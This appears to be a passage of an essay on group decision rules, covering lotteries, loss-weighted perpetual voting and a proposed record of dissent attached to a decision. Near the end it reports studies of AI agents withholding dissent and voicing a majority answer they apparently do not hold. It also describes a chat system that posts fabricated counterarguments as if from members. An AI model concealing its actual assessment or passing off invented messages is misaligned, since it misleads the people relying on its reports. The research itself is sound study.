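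Suppose everyone values their favourite budget at 1, the other side's favourite at 0 and B at 0.8. The draw is worth 0.6 to each of the sixty and 0.4 to each of the forty, so all 100 gain by promising to accept B. If B were worth only 0.5, the sixty would prefer the draw. The forty's chance of winning the draw gives them bargaining power they would lack under majority rule, where the sixty are certain to get A and would reject B at any value below 1.

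### When the same people decide again

The draw gives the forty their share only on average, so in a single year they may get nothing. If the assembly votes every year, it can instead keep track of who lost earlier votes. In *Perpetual Voting*, Lackner and Maly (2021) study rules that do this.

A simple rule gives each person a weight of 1 plus the number of votes they have lost. Suppose the sixty always want an A-type budget and the forty always want a C-type one, with ties going to A.

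| Year | Weight for A | Weight for C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 40 | A |
| 2 | 60 | 80 | C |
| 3 | 120 | 80 | A |
| 4 | 120 | 120 | A |
| 5 | 120 | 160 | C |

The pattern then repeats, so over ten years A wins six times and C four times. *Optimal bounds for dissatisfaction in perpetual voting* (2025) calls this simple proportionality and discusses limits on "dry spells", or runs of consecutive losses for one voter. Here the forty never lose more than twice in a row. A year in which everyone gets what they want changes no weights under this rule, so it doesn't disturb the pattern.

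With three groups, the same rule can leave the smallest with no wins. Suppose groups of 60, 30 and 10 each want a different budget every year. The sixty soon win two years in three, and the thirty win one in three. After t years, each of the larger groups has a weight of about 20t and the ten have about 10t, so the ten never win. Lackner and Maly test perpetual rules against quotas borrowed from the rules for dividing parliamentary seats. A lower quota would guarantee the ten at least one win in ten years.

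Counting losses also gives every decision the same weight, so a loss on the colour of the town's benches cancels out a win on the budget. And a tally of wins can show the forty that their turn is coming, but it doesn't explain to anyone else why they wanted C.

### The costs of visible dissent

Every rule so far ends in one action, which doesn't show that the forty disagreed. Publishing their disagreement beside it has drawbacks, most obviously delay. Dissent rates take no extra time if the ballots already contain the comparisons. Written reasons do take time, but people can write them after the decision takes effect. Reopening decisions causes more delay. If contractors expect the town to change its budget in March, they may wait until April to start work. So a group needs to say in advance what would reopen a decision and refuse other requests to do so.

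People may also exaggerate their dissent. Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved that nearly every voting rule gives someone a reason to misreport, and a public record can add another. In a matched discussion, the person who claims to care more wins. Under perpetual voting, someone who likes A and is sure it will win can vote for C, be counted as losing, and get extra weight in next year's vote. The remedy is to make manipulating the record as unrewarding as possible. If the same ballot decides the budget and supplies the dissent rate, people who misstate their preference risk changing the result. If only new evidence can reopen the decision, they gain nothing by protesting more loudly. Some methods have better protection built in. Fain and colleagues show that with one such method, when the options lie on a line, nobody gains by misstating their favourite if everyone else is honest.

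In a small group, leaving out a lone objector's name may not be enough to protect them. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) describes a chat system that receives members' objections privately, rewrites them, and posts them as its own. When nobody objects, the system makes up a counterargument, so the other members can't tell whether a given message came from a person.

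That protects the dissenter, but the messages can't be used to count dissenters, because nobody holds some of the objections. A group that needs both protection and a count can use such a system during the discussion, then hold a secret ballot and publish a coarse figure such as "fewer than ten". Reporting a unanimous vote would still reveal how everyone voted.

Publishing dissent may also give standing to harmful views. In June 2026, Kazeev and Phan argued in *Position* that developers shouldn't train AI systems to match the spread of human preferences. They want a fixed floor, with systems aiming to be competent while staying factually accurate, honest and lawful. Above that floor, a system should adapt to local language and conventions and present a range of views on real trade-offs, such as growth against conservation. If a view falls below the floor, its popularity shouldn't count. One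 of their examples is the belief that a child needs physical punishment to be raised properly, which UNICEF estimates about 30 percent of adults worldwide hold.

Kazeev and Phan consider the objection that this floor of accuracy, competence, honesty and lawfulness is itself a product of Western culture. They reply that each part has an outside test. Accuracy is checked against reality, competence against results, honesty against what the system itself represents as true, and lawfulness by whether rules apply predictably to everyone. I find this persuasive for accuracy and honesty, but it doesn't settle all of their own cases. They report that physical punishment at home is lawful in more than 130 jurisdictions. A parent there who asks for advice on it may not be asking for anything false, dishonest or illegal. To refuse, the system has to judge the advice by the harm to the child, and they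 say elsewhere that choosing which outcome counts can be a legitimate value trade-off.

Kazeev and Phan's argument concerns what a system recommends, and it is compatible with keeping a record of what people think. A report that "thirty percent of adults hold this view" can be accurate even if nobody should act on the view. The figure might still make the view seem respectable, so the information published with it matters. A group can publish the figure without repeating insults, and can mark a factual claim as false where the evidence shows that it is. Kazeev and Phan want developers to publish numbered versions of the floor with reasons, and to let affected communities, researchers and regulators challenge them.

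### One action, with a record attached

These replies point to a design that keeps the action apart from the record. The group takes one action under a rule it chose beforehand. It then attaches three things: the dissent rate for each relevant comparison, the reasons on each side, and a condition for reopening the decision. The town's entry might look like this:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Action | The town adopts budget A for next year |
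| Dissent rate | A over B 40%, A over C 40%, A over D 0% |
| Reasons of the sixty | A repairs the roads before they need rebuilding |
| Reasons of the forty | The road repairs will cost more than planned, and schools need the money more |
| Condition for reopening | If road spending is 10% over plan by 30 June, the assembly votes again on the money not yet spent |

Officials can follow the first line without reading the rest. The other lines record what the losers thought, like a court's dissenting opinion, but they don't change the instruction or require officials to do half of A and half of C.

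The forty gave two reasons for their dissent, but the condition for reopening the decision covers only one. The town can check in June whether the repairs have overrun, but no spending report will settle whether schools matter more than roads, because that is a difference in values. A group that offers only factual conditions treats every dissenter as someone who has made a forecast. Disagreements over values need another kind of condition, such as a fixed date for a new vote, a petition of a certain size, or the forty's turn under a perpetual rule.

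If people vote only after a discussion, the record omits the dissent of anyone who gave way during it, so the assembly also needs a private ballot beforehand, as in a deliberative poll.

### What tests there are

Psychologists have studied hidden disagreement since the 1950s, when Solomon Asch had actors give plainly wrong answers about the length of a line. Many participants went along with the actors, but far fewer did when they could write their answers privately. Researchers now look for similar behaviour in AI agents. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (Mansuri, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models groups whose members may keep quiet about disagreeing, come to believe an answer they have stated, reconsider when they see dissent, and move towards the right answer. When the researchers told agents not to withhold dissent, discussion's advantage over a plain majority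 vote grew.

*Silent Dissent* (2026) found that when agents gave in and stated the majority's answer, researchers could still detect inside them the premise that had led to their own answer. The researchers caution that this doesn't show that the agents believed the premise. The trace also depended on how the agents came to conform. On the study's measure, it was between 0.48 and 0.79 in four models before any pressure, but when a coordinator ordered every agent to give a set answer, it fell to 0.25 in one model and to 0.04 or less in the other three. The peers in the main tests were scripted, and in free debate only one model gave in often enough to study. Still, the results favour collecting each agent's answer before it hears the others or receives an order.

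Reasons can disappear as well as votes. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) finds that when AI agents deliberate, facts drop out as the agents' positions grow more alike. It suggests a shared ledger of evidence and explicit tracking of caveats, which would be close to the record described above, but leaves testing them to later work.

Results from AI agents can't show how people would react to such a record. *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026) comes closest, with a study of losers' consent, the willingness of people on the losing side to accept a result. Its system uses interviews to show participants each other's experiences, and the study measures whether they feel heard, reflect on the issue and trust the outcome. But seeing other people's experiences is different from receiving a decision with a dissent rate and a way to reopen it. A direct test would give some groups only the decision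 and others the same decision with the full record, then compare how the losers in each respond.

The reopening condition has the least evidence behind it. None of these studies measures how often groups would use one, or whether their second decision would be better than the first.
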